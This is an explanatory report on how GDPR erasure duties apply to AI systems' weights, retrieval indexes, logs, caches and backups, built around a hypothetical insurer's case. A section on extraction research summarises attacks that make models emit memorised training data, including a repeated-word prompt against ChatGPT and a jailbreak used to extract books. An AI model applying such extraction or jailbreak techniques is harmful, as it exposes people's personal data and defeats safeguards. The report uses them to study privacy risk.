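# Erasing personal data from deployed AI systems: how deletion duties divide among weights, retrieval indexes, logs and caches

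## What does a duty to erase cover, and where does an AI system keep personal data?

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, lets a person demand that an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. In the EU, the right comes from Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the main EU law on personal data. The article names no technology, so it applies to both a customer database and a chatbot, but the chatbot is much harder to search. A company that runs a chatbot may keep personal data in half a dozen places, in forms that range from plain text to billions of numbers that nobody can read. Some of those places belong to other companies.

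### The right and its limits

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Location data or an online identifier qualifies even without a name if it points to someone. Processing means any operation on such data, including storage, retrieval and use, so keeping a copy counts as processing even if no one opens it. Article 17 does not distinguish between storage media, so the duty to erase applies to personal data wherever it is stored.

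The duty to erase falls on the controller, the body that decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data is processed. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An insurer that sets up a chatbot for its customers is a controller for that use, and a cloud company that only stores the insurer's files on its instructions is a processor. With AI systems the roles are often less clear, because several companies are involved in the same model.

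Asking is not enough to have data erased. At least one of six grounds has to apply:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or processed them;
- the person withdraws consent, and the processing has no other legal ground;
- the person objects to the processing and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue, or the person objects to direct marketing;
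- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child on the basis of consent.

Under Article 17(3), the duty does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for any of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; complying with a legal obligation, performing a public-interest task or exercising official authority; public health; archiving, research or statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair; or establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

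The phrase "to the extent" means that one request can get different answers for different copies of the same data. An insurer in a lawsuit over a claim may well need the claim file, but it is less likely to need the same facts in a chatbot's search index. Cost and technical difficulty are not among the exceptions, although France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, gives them weight when a request concerns a trained model, as its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains.

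Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. Under Article 12(3), the controller must tell the person what it has done about a request within one month of receiving it. It may take two further months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must announce the extension, with reasons, within the first month. A controller that decides not to act also has at most one month to give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority (the national data-protection regulator) or go to court. Requests are free, but the controller may charge a fee or refuse if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, and it bears the burden of showing that.

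Under Article 11, a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not gather extra information just to identify them. If it can show that it cannot tell which data concern the person asking, the right to erasure does not apply unless that person supplies information that links them to their data. The CNIL suggests an image or the person's online username.

Some of these rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus reform package. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states' position keeps the present one, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The member states also want to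 simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, which could affect erasure more directly, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has its own position. The existing wording applies until the institutions adopt a final text.

In 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, coordinated a check on how organisations handle erasure requests. Thirty-two authorities took part and 764 controllers responded, most of which had received no erasure requests in two years. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes controllers that could not locate all the data a request covered because they had no structured way of mapping it. One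 treated emails as out of scope by default. Many left out backups without giving a justification. Some let customers close an account but kept the data in internal systems, and seemed to think that this met the request. Each authority chose its own controllers, so the report is better evidence of how erasure fails than of how often it fails.

Those failures can all occur without AI. The EDPB advises controllers to map personal data and where it is stored, so that they know where to search when a request arrives. For an AI system, that map includes some unfamiliar locations.

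### A hypothetical policyholder

In a hypothetical case, a policyholder asks her insurer to erase her data. The insurer runs a chat assistant for customers and staff. The assistant is built on a base model, a general-purpose language model that a developer trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The insurer fine-tuned this model, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller collection of its own material, including the policyholder's emails. The same emails are also in the assistant's retrieval index.

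A separate hosting company runs the fine-tuned model on its machines. Both the insurer and the host log the policyholder's chats. The insurer's cache contains one answer about her, and the insurer backs up its systems every night. A newspaper once published an article about her, which may have been in the base model's training data.

We assume that her request is valid for at least some of the data. The insurer also keeps her emails in its mailboxes and claim files, but those are ordinary records and raise no questions specific to AI.

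### One prompt, from question to backup

Suppose that some weeks before her request she asked the assistant whether the insurer had settled her claim for water damage. Producing the answer involved nearly every data store in the system. These stores differ in the form in which they keep personal data and in whether anyone can address a single record, meaning find it and remove it without disturbing the rest.

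The application first looked up relevant documents and added them to her question, because a model's weights contain little or nothing about the current state of a claim. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The insurer had already cut its emails into short passages and used a smaller model to turn each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The index stores each embedding, usually with the passage itself, an identifier and a note of the source. When a question comes in, the application turns it into an embedding too and fetches the passages whose embeddings are nearest.

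An index entry is about as easy to target for deletion as anything in the system, because each entry corresponds to one passage. The CNIL counts a connected knowledge base among the special cases in which it is technically possible for a person to exercise their rights. But a passage about the policyholder may be in a neighbour's email, filed under the neighbour's name. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) also points out that an index can suppress a record without deleting it, so an empty search result does not prove erasure.

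The application then assembled the prompt by joining its standing instructions, the passages from her emails, the earlier turns of the conversation and her question into one text. That text needs to exist only in working memory, and only until the answer is finished. If nothing records it, there is nothing to erase. But any component that records the prompt holds pieces of her emails as well as her question, so material from the index ends up in places where nobody planned to put it.

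Many assistants also insert notes from past conversations at this stage. These notes store the same information in another place, often shortened or paraphrased. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on deleting data from assistants with long-term memory, reports that ChatGPT users can delete a whole conversation or remove an item from the memory summaries, but cannot remove one prompt and keep the rest of the conversation. Removing an item from the summaries does not guarantee that the information is removed from the chat history.

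*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent memory, likewise finds that ChatGPT has separate deletion operations for memory, chat history, files and connected apps. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) regards erasing what such a system has inferred as the hard part, harder than deleting the message the user points to. For simplicity, the insurer's assistant stores no such inferences.

The prompt travelled from the insurer to the host, where the model computed an answer. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through billions of weights to produce the next token, repeating this until the answer is complete. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the policyholder's chats can change them only if someone later uses those chats as training data. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) note in *Models in the dark* that some operators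 reuse both inputs and outputs for further training.

Whatever the weights hold about the policyholder got there during training. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of steps, and each step changes many of them. The contribution of any one document is therefore "diffuse", in the CNIL's word, and methods for tracing it are still being researched. No row or field in the weights belongs to her. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) contrasts language models with search engines, where the right to be forgotten first became familiar. A search engine's operator can remove a link, but a language model stores information implicitly across its parameters, with no direct connection back to the training data.

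Models nonetheless reproduce parts of their training text, sometimes word for word. This retention is called memorisation, and it is uneven. A model may retain nothing recoverable from a given email, and it may also produce a statement about a person that appeared in no training document. Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that finding out what a model has stored requires examining the model itself, because examining the training set is not enough. The closest equivalent to looking up a record is to prompt the model and check its output. Regulators disagree about whether weights count as personal data.

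The collection of emails that the insurer assembled for fine-tuning is an ordinary file, separate from the weights. If the insurer kept it, staff can search it for her name and delete what they find, but doing so won't change the finished weights.

The person making the request may also confuse the model with the rest of the system. If the assistant tells the policyholder something about her claim, she may reasonably suppose that the model contains it, when the application has just fetched it from the index. The CNIL warns about this confusion because it can lead people to send requests to the wrong company.

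Before reaching the user, the answer may have passed through an output filter, which checks the text and blocks or alters parts of it. The filter stores rules rather than documents, but a rule that suppresses statements about a particular person has to contain her name or some stand-in for it, so the filter can also hold a small amount of personal data. An operator can add or remove rules individually. The filter changes what users see without changing the model's weights.

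By the time the answer appeared on her screen, the insurer and the host had each made a log entry. The insurer's log contains her question, the answer, the time and her customer number, and possibly the full prompt with the email passages in it. The host's log contains whatever reached the host. Both are mostly plain text. A search by customer number should find her own chats at the insurer, but it will miss a conversation in which an employee asked the assistant about her. The host may see only the insurer's account and a request number, in which case it cannot pick out her chats until the insurer identifies them. A court can also order a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete.

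The application also saved the answer in a cache so that it could respond at once if the same question came again. An answer cache pairs a question, or the question's embedding, with a finished answer. The host may also run a cache that stores intermediate numbers from the model's computation, so that a later prompt with the same opening takes less work to process. Both kinds find entries by the text of the prompt and don't need a record of whom the text concerns. Entries usually expire on their own. To remove one sooner, an operator has to know which question produced it or empty the whole cache.

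That night the backup copied the index, the logs and everything else on the insurer's disks. If the insurer deletes an email from the index on a Tuesday, Monday night's backup still has it. Deleting one person's data from a backup is awkward because a backup is meant to preserve an exact state. Controllers told the authorities in the EDPB's exercise that they sometimes cannot change part of a backup because they must preserve it as a whole, and *Forget the Lineage* treats backups that an operator cannot rewrite as a standard problem.

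*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) follows an erasure request along much the same route, through the chat history, memory and its summaries, cache entries, the passages and embeddings in the index, and the records of the system's activity. The request then "stops at the weights". The book's answer is that the weights must never have been trained on the data. This is sensible advice for a company that has not yet started training, but the insurer has already fine-tuned on the policyholder's emails, and it never had any say over what the developer of the base model collected from the web.

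### The copies and the questions they raise

The table lists the copies in the policyholder's case. The middle column shows who physically holds each one, which does not determine who is legally responsible for it.

| Copy | Who holds it | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from her emails, with embeddings, in the retrieval index | Insurer | Does a delete command remove the entry, or only hide it from search? |
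| Her emails in the file assembled for fine-tuning, if the insurer kept it | Insurer | Is it enough to delete the file and leave the trained model as it is? |
| Whatever the fine-tuned weights retain of her emails | Host, which runs the model for the insurer | Are the weights personal data, and can anyone remove one person from them? |
| Her chats in the insurer's log | Insurer | How long may the insurer keep them after her request? |
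| Her chats in the host's log | Host | Who has to tell the host, and must the host then delete them? |
| One answer about her in the answer cache | Insurer | Can the insurer find the entry, or may it wait for the entry to expire? |
| Older copies of the index and logs in nightly backups | Insurer | What stops erased data from coming back when the insurer restores a backup? |
| The news article, if it was in the base model's training data | Developer, for the training data; developer and host, for weights derived from it | Which company must act, and would a filter on the answers be enough? |

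## Do trained weights count as personal data?

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so nobody can use it to have data erased from an anonymous model's weights. If the insurer's fine-tuned model were anonymous, the policyholder's request would still cover the index, logs and training file, but the insurer could leave the model unchanged. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a company may also keep running a model that it trained unlawfully and then made anonymous, because the GDPR does not cover an operation that involves no personal data.

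The Irish data-protection authority asked for the opinion in September 2024, noting that national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities have to decide case by case.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

Some models cannot count as anonymous because their developers built them to supply personal data from the training set. The EDPB's examples are a voice generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person, and a model designed to answer questions about particular people with personal data from its training.

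A general-purpose language model is not designed to provide personal data, but its weights may still have "absorbed" such data in mathematical form. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats such a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the weights, with little or no use of the query interface, is insignificant. The likelihood of someone obtaining personal data by querying the model, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data was used in training, so a low average likelihood is not enough.

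Both also depend on what people might realistically try. The GDPR's phrase, in recital 26, is "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. Authorities judge this on objective factors:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual and precise the records are;
- the context in which the developer releases or uses the model;
- the extra information that would identify someone, and who could get it;
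- the cost and time needed to get it;
- the technology available now, and how it is developing.

The evaluation must also consider people who were never meant to have the model, such as someone with a leaked copy. A model that only a company's own staff can reach may need less testing than one that anybody can download. But the evaluation must cover direct access to the model even if the controller offers only a chat window. An output filter makes it less likely that someone will obtain personal data through queries, but it may do nothing to prevent them from extracting the data directly from the model.

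The controller has to document all this. The EDPB wants authorities to look at which sources the developer chose and excluded, how it filtered personal data before training, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the weights. They should also look at audits and attack tests, including who ran them, when, how and with what results. Withstanding one known attack does not show that a model would resist others. If the documents do not allow an authority to confirm that the measures were effective, it can find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability, whatever the weights contain.

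### The CNIL's procedure

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out a procedure for providers to apply the test. Anyone who trains a model on personal data has to carry out the analysis and document it.

The provider first looks for signs that the model may have memorised training data. These include names or exact birth dates in the data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and a model designed to generate text. The insurer's model shows several of these signs. The emails contain names and addresses, and the same sentences probably appear many times because replies quote earlier messages. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, and they may still be required when there are no signs.

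The tests range from easy attacks to hard ones. A tester may try to make the model reproduce its training text, or may try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. Membership inference matters even for models that don't generate text. One of the CNIL's examples is a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' histories and where they live. Some areas have few patients in the data, so an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of those patients has cancer.

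When an easy attack extracts personal data from a model, the provider can either stop testing and assume that every type of data in the training set is just as easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out which types are at risk. The CNIL describes a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on pseudonymised medical reports, in which codes or similar substitutes replace the patients' identities. Simple queries extract personal data from the public pre-training text but nothing from the reports. The GDPR already applies at that point, but the hospital has good reason to keep testing because the safeguards it needs depend on whether medical data can also be extracted.

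If a model does not qualify as anonymous, its provider may still try to build a system around it whose use falls outside the GDPR. The system would block direct access to the model, limit who can use it and alter its outputs. The provider must then have the system tested with attacks, and the likelihood of extracting personal data must be insignificant, as it must for a model. The CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check the provider's claim that the GDPR does not apply.

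A finding of anonymity can also become invalid. If a new technique extracts personal data from a model considered anonymous, the provider has to consider whether this is a data breach, which it may have to report to the CNIL within 72 hours. A provider that did a sound analysis and responds properly may escape liability, but the CNIL can still require it to retrain or withdraw the model if the incident is serious enough.

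### The Hamburg objection

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued the opposite in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which holds that a large language model stores no personal data. On this view, storing the model is not processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights only over the inputs and outputs of the system built around it.

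The authority argued that neither tokens nor weights refer to anyone. Many tokens are only fragments of words, so a name may be split into several, and training adjusts the weights to capture how the tokens relate to one another. By contrast, identifiers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, can single out a person. The authority also argued that if a model outputs somebody's name and birthday, it has generated the text anew from probabilities, and a match with the training data does not prove that the weights stored it. The authority knew about extraction attacks but doubted that they generally count as means reasonably likely to be used, given the effort involved.

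The argument's weak point is the step from individual weights to the whole model. No single byte of a compressed personnel file refers to anyone either, but the file is personal data because ordinary software can restore the text. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, including information that someone has to infer from a model's parameters or get by querying it.

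California's legislature uses a similar comparison. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy act, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed and encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. The wording has no threshold of likelihood, so on its face it is stricter than the EDPB's test. Its practical reach may still be narrower, because California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act excludes much publicly available information. A newspaper article in a base model's training data would probably fall outside that right.

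Models differ from compressed files in a way that supports Hamburg's position. Decompressing a file always returns the whole file, whereas a model reproduces some passages of its training text with some probability and most of the text not at all. This is a good reason not to treat every model as a store of personal data, but it does not justify exempting all models.

### Two copyright courts on whether weights contain copies

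In November 2025 two courts considered a similar question in copyright law and reached opposite results a week apart.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court in London accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that these weights were not one because they had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs.

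The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT would output largely verbatim in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court held that the weights contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed there only as probability values spread across the parameters. It also held that OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, because memorising a work goes beyond analysing it.

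Neither judgment was final. OpenAI could appeal the Munich judgment, and the London judge gave Getty permission to take the "infringing copy" point to the Court of Appeal.

The courts split partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show the Munich court recognisable lyrics, while the London case proceeded on the basis that the model did not store the images. Both courts also applied copyright law, which concerns whether someone has copied a work. Data-protection law covers whether anyone can obtain information about a person, even in paraphrase, so a model could contain no copy in the London sense and still fail the EDPB's test. The Munich ruling is more useful here because the court rejected Hamburg's premise that text stops being present once training has spread it over many numbers.

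### Identifiable to whom?

Even if weights hold information about a person, they might be personal data for one company and not for another. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a Court of Justice of the EU press release on *EDPS v SRB*, describes a case about this kind of difference, though the case did not involve AI.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's identity with a random code. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have told the commenters it was sharing their data.

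The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. It can be personal for the SRB, which has the key, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people who wrote the comments. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so that duty depended on the SRB's viewpoint, regardless of whether the data was personal for Deloitte. The case fell under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) points out that the regulation's definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's.

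Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* concludes that a company that trains on third-party data, and cannot re-identify the people in it, may be able to argue that the GDPR does not cover the data. Stalla-Bourdillon reads the ruling more cautiously. On her reading, the recipient must be unable to undo the pseudonymisation, and the pseudonymisation must also withstand other methods of re-identification, such as cross-checking with public information. Whoever claims the data is anonymous seems to have to show both. The Court considered only the expected recipient, but a leak or an open release can expose the data to unexpected ones.

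For weights, the ruling probably helps most when the developer pseudonymised the data before training, as the CNIL's hospital did. It helps much less when the model can output a person's name together with a fact about them, because anyone who reads that output can identify the person without a key.

The insurer's host might still argue that it holds only numbers and cannot identify anyone from them. One difficulty is that the host is a processor, acting on the insurer's instructions. The EDPS argued that Deloitte was also a processor and that its position should therefore not be separated from the SRB's, but the Court did not need to decide the point. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, whose guidance Stalla-Bourdillon quotes, does not let a processor rely on its own inability to identify people.

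The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data by adding a relative test. According to White, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. They also opposed letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

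The member states added provisions on pseudonymisation instead of the new definition. An earlier Council of the EU working paper proposed a new Article 29a. This article would move part of recital 26, including the "means reasonably likely" test, into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on applying it.

The Parliament could reopen the issue. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, some of which would narrow the scope of protection, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb. At the start of December 2026, the Parliament had not announced a position.

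### What researchers have extracted

Researchers have used several methods to measure how much a given model retains, which none of the legal arguments can establish. Most of the best recent figures are for books, because anyone can compare a book with the model's output.

The EDPB cites an older study that dealt with personal data directly. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model began printing training text instead. About $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and roughly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a helpful assistant, and in ordinary use it showed little sign of having memorised this material.

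When a model's weights are open, researchers can calculate how likely it is to reproduce a text without waiting for it to do so. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the next 50 would follow word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to continue a passage correctly more than half the time. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, was 0.13%. A 50% chance of getting all 50 tokens right requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

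Commercial models behind chat interfaces also reproduce long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four such models from 2025 the opening of a book, asked them to continue, and measured how much of the book they returned in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 77% and Grok 3 about 70% without any attempt to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced some books almost whole, but only after a jailbreak, a prompt altered to defeat its refusals. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and stopped after about 4%.

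Famous books such as *Harry Potter* appear in training sets many times, in copies and quotations, and the CNIL lists duplication as a warning sign of memorisation. Information about a private person is usually repeated far less, as is the text of a lesser-known book such as *Sandman Slim*, so a single newspaper article about the policyholder is much less likely to be recoverable.

Model size gives another reason to expect uneven retention. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny part of a modern training set. It could not store everything, but it could still store a particular person's name and diagnosis, which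 take up only a few dozen bytes.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting closer to the insurer's fine-tuning on emails. Adding some people's details to the training data increased the memorisation of other people's details, in one setting by about 7.5 times. A person's risk therefore depends partly on who else is in the data, and a developer cannot simply reuse an old analysis after further training.

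### What can "insignificant" mean?

The EDPB gives no numerical threshold. Stalla-Bourdillon quotes the Court in *EDPS v SRB*, which held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant", but this still leaves open what to count when measuring that risk.

Suppose that a single query reveals a certain fact about someone with probability p. The query fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

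1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each query has a probability p = 0.001 of revealing a fact, a thousand queries will reveal it with a probability of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and 693 queries are enough for even odds. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* and argue that testing a model with one attempt per passage underestimates what it has memorised.

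| Probability per query | After 1,000 queries | After 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt achieves nothing, so the attacker has to vary the wording. Real attackers do this, and some variants work much better than others.

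The attacker also has to recognise the right answer. At p = 0.001, the fact may appear in only one of 1,000 replies, with many of the others equally plausible. Someone looking for an unknown diagnosis may be unable to tell which reply is correct, whereas someone checking song lyrics can. This makes extraction less useful to the attacker but doesn't necessarily make the model anonymous, because the EDPB counts inaccurate personal data too.

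"Insignificant" makes more sense as a description of how likely an attacker with a realistic amount of time, money and access is to obtain data about a given person over a whole attack. The test cannot be about the likelihood per query, because almost any figure looks small for one query and a program can send thousands. This reading also fits the EDPB's references to cost and time. It means a provider should state how many attempts its tests allowed for. To keep the total probability under 1% across a million queries, the probability per query has to be below about 1 in 100 million, and testers cannot confirm a figure like that by sampling a few thousand answers.

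Anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability of a particular sentence without sampling, as Cooper and colleagues did with books. This includes sentences about a person. Query limits don't prevent it. A high probability may be a good guess based on general patterns, so the tester has to compare it with the probabilities of similar sentences about people who were not in the training data.

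On this reading, a large general-purpose model trained on web text is very unlikely to be anonymous, because it would have to be anonymous with respect to every person in the training data, including politicians whose details appear on thousands of pages. A small model trained with strong differential privacy is much more likely to be anonymous.

However, the failure of the model as a whole does not settle the policyholder's request. A model can fail because of one much-quoted politician and hold nothing recoverable about the policyholder. Her right to erasure covers only data concerning her, so its application to the weights depends on whether they retain anything from her emails or the article, and whether anyone can find out.

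## What does regulators' guidance ask for in each component?

The GDPR has no separate rules for weights, retrieval indexes or logs, so data-protection authorities have written guidance on how its general rules apply to them. The guidance shows how an authority is likely to judge a complaint, but it is not law, and a court may disagree. Departing from the guidance does not in itself break a rule, but the insurer would then have to justify its own reading of Article 17.

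Some of these documents carry more weight than others. If a national authority does not follow an EDPB opinion, such as the one on AI models, the Board can settle the matter with a binding decision under Article 65 of the GDPR. The CNIL's guidance on people's rights, whose English version dates from January 2026, gives the view of one authority. Germany's federal and state authorities publish joint positions through their conference, the DSK, but each makes its own decisions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies a separate British version of the GDPR, and EDPB guidelines do not bind it. The ICO (2026) listed a code of practice on AI among its plans for 2026/27.

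### Training data

The easier part of the policyholder's request is erasure from the file of emails that the insurer assembled for fine-tuning. The CNIL considers requests about training datasets broadly comparable to those about other large datasets. Under the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, a controller is unlikely to have a good reason to refuse such a request, because removing one person rarely affects the purpose of the training. The controller also may not call a request manifestly unfounded or excessive just because AI makes it harder to fulfil.

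The insurer can search its file for her name, but many training sets no longer contain names, though they may still single people out. In the ICO's example, a retailer's data includes a pattern of purchases unique to one customer, who could send in a list of recent purchases so that the retailer can find the matching record. When scraped text is too large to search by keyword, the CNIL suggests that the developer keep an index of the web addresses it scraped and ask for the addresses of the pages concerned, although the GDPR does not require such an index.

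If the controller has shared the dataset, Article 19 requires it to tell the recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends adding a clause to the dataset's licence that requires re-users to erase the data too.

In the ICO's view, the insurer's duty to delete the policyholder's data extends to a model only if the model contains the data or someone can use it to infer the data. The CNIL wants controllers to tell people whether they have interpreted a request as covering the dataset or the model, particularly when deleting data from the dataset will not affect an existing model. The insurer should therefore give the policyholder an answer about both the dataset and the model.

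It is less clear how long a developer should keep its training data. According to the CNIL, a controller that cannot identify people in a dataset need not keep it just in case someone later asks for erasure. But *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report by an outside expert for the EDPB, points out that retraining a model without one person's data requires everyone else's. It recommends that developers record where their data came from and log every change to the model. A developer that deletes its training data early holds less personal data, but it gives up retraining, the most reliable way to remove someone's data from the weights.

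### Finding one person in the weights

If the model is not anonymous, the controller has to establish whether the model holds anything about the person making the request. This is easy with some models. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, keeps some of its training examples to help it sort new cases, and the ICO wants controllers to implement such models so that they can easily retrieve those examples.

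The controller of a language model may be able to rely on Article 11 by showing that it cannot identify the person in the weights. The CNIL accepts this but expects the provider to try to identify the person first. The provider should tell people what information would help. If it still has the training data, it can look for the person there and then test whether the model reproduces what it found. If it no longer has the data, it can work out what the model might have retained from the kinds of data it used. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative models prepare a list of carefully selected prompts for these tests.

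A developer may also ask the person for prompts that make the model output the data, for instance by asking it to complete a news article about them. A correct completion may still be a guess based on other data. The policyholder's chats also go through the retrieval index, so the insurer would have to switch retrieval off for the test.

If the tests find her data, the CNIL requires the insurer to confirm this to her. If they find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends that the insurer tell her the model may still have memorised her data.

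In a 2024 ICO consultation, industry bodies argued that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot tell whom it concerns. The ICO's response, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, warned organisations not to treat Article 11 as a way to avoid their obligations. They have to assess case by case whether they can identify the person. The ICO also recognises that a controller may need evidence from the person to tell whether a request about a model has any basis. It wants controllers to test regularly for leaks on their own initiative, which would relieve people of some of that burden.

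Bavaria's data-protection commissioner is more lenient towards organisations that use someone else's model. In *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung*, a guide for Bavarian public bodies, Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues (2026) expect that a body using an external language model can in principle rely on Article 11 for the model's training data. They doubt that the person concerned could supply information that changes this. They also do not expect such a body to attack the model to answer an access request, whereas the CNIL mentions membership inference as one way to find out what a model has learned.

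The CNIL's guidance and the Bavarian guide differ partly because the CNIL writes mainly for developers, while the Bavarian guide is for organisations that buy a finished system. The insurer is in both positions. It chose the emails for fine-tuning and can test for them, but it has no access to the base model's training data, so it cannot check whether that data included the newspaper article.

### When cost can outweigh a request

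Once the controller has found someone's data in a model, the CNIL weighs the person's interests against the controller's freedom to conduct a business. It considers how sensitive the data is and the harm that could come from disclosing it or from false statements the model generates, such as that the person committed a crime or has died. It also considers whether a remedy is feasible, how much computing, staff and money it would require, and its environmental impact.

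In one CNIL example, a large language model trained on many public sources gives users correct information about the functions of certain public figures, and one of those figures asks to be erased. The controller may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In a second example, a developer has trained a model for insurance companies on real cases, and the model is not anonymous because anonymity would have undermined its performance. A person who had not objected to being in the training data discovers that certain questions make the model output the financial settlement of their claim. The controller must in principle propose a solution.

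Most of the facts in the policyholder's case point towards the second outcome. Her emails are private, and the insurer can repeat its fine-tuning for a small fraction of what it would cost to retrain the base model. But nobody has yet seen the model reveal anything about her. The CNIL's claimant could show an actual leak, and even then the CNIL did not say the model had to be retrained.

The legal basis for this weighing is narrower than the examples suggest. The CNIL reasons that the right to erasure mostly follows from the right to object, and that a controller can override an objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds. Article 17 also lets people demand erasure if the processing was unlawful or they have withdrawn consent, and neither ground involves the same balancing. If the insurer had no lawful basis for training on the emails, the expense of retraining would be a much weaker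 reason to refuse erasure.

The CNIL also warns controllers that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse now, if techniques for unlearning and for identifying people in models improve. The insurer would be wise to keep a record of refused requests so that it can reopen them, although this is not in the guidance. A controller that relies on an exception has to warn people in advance that their rights are restricted.

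### Retraining first, filters second

For models that are not anonymous, the CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy because it removes data from the model itself. The controller deletes the person's data from the training set and retrains the model, which it can do periodically to handle several requests together. The usual deadlines still apply, but the extent of the retraining can justify the two-month extension. If the next training run is later than that, the controller may use filters in the meantime.

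Retraining achieves little if customers keep using the old model, so the provider has to supply the new version, if necessary under a contract that requires users to update. The CNIL also wants providers to encourage recipients to delete earlier versions.

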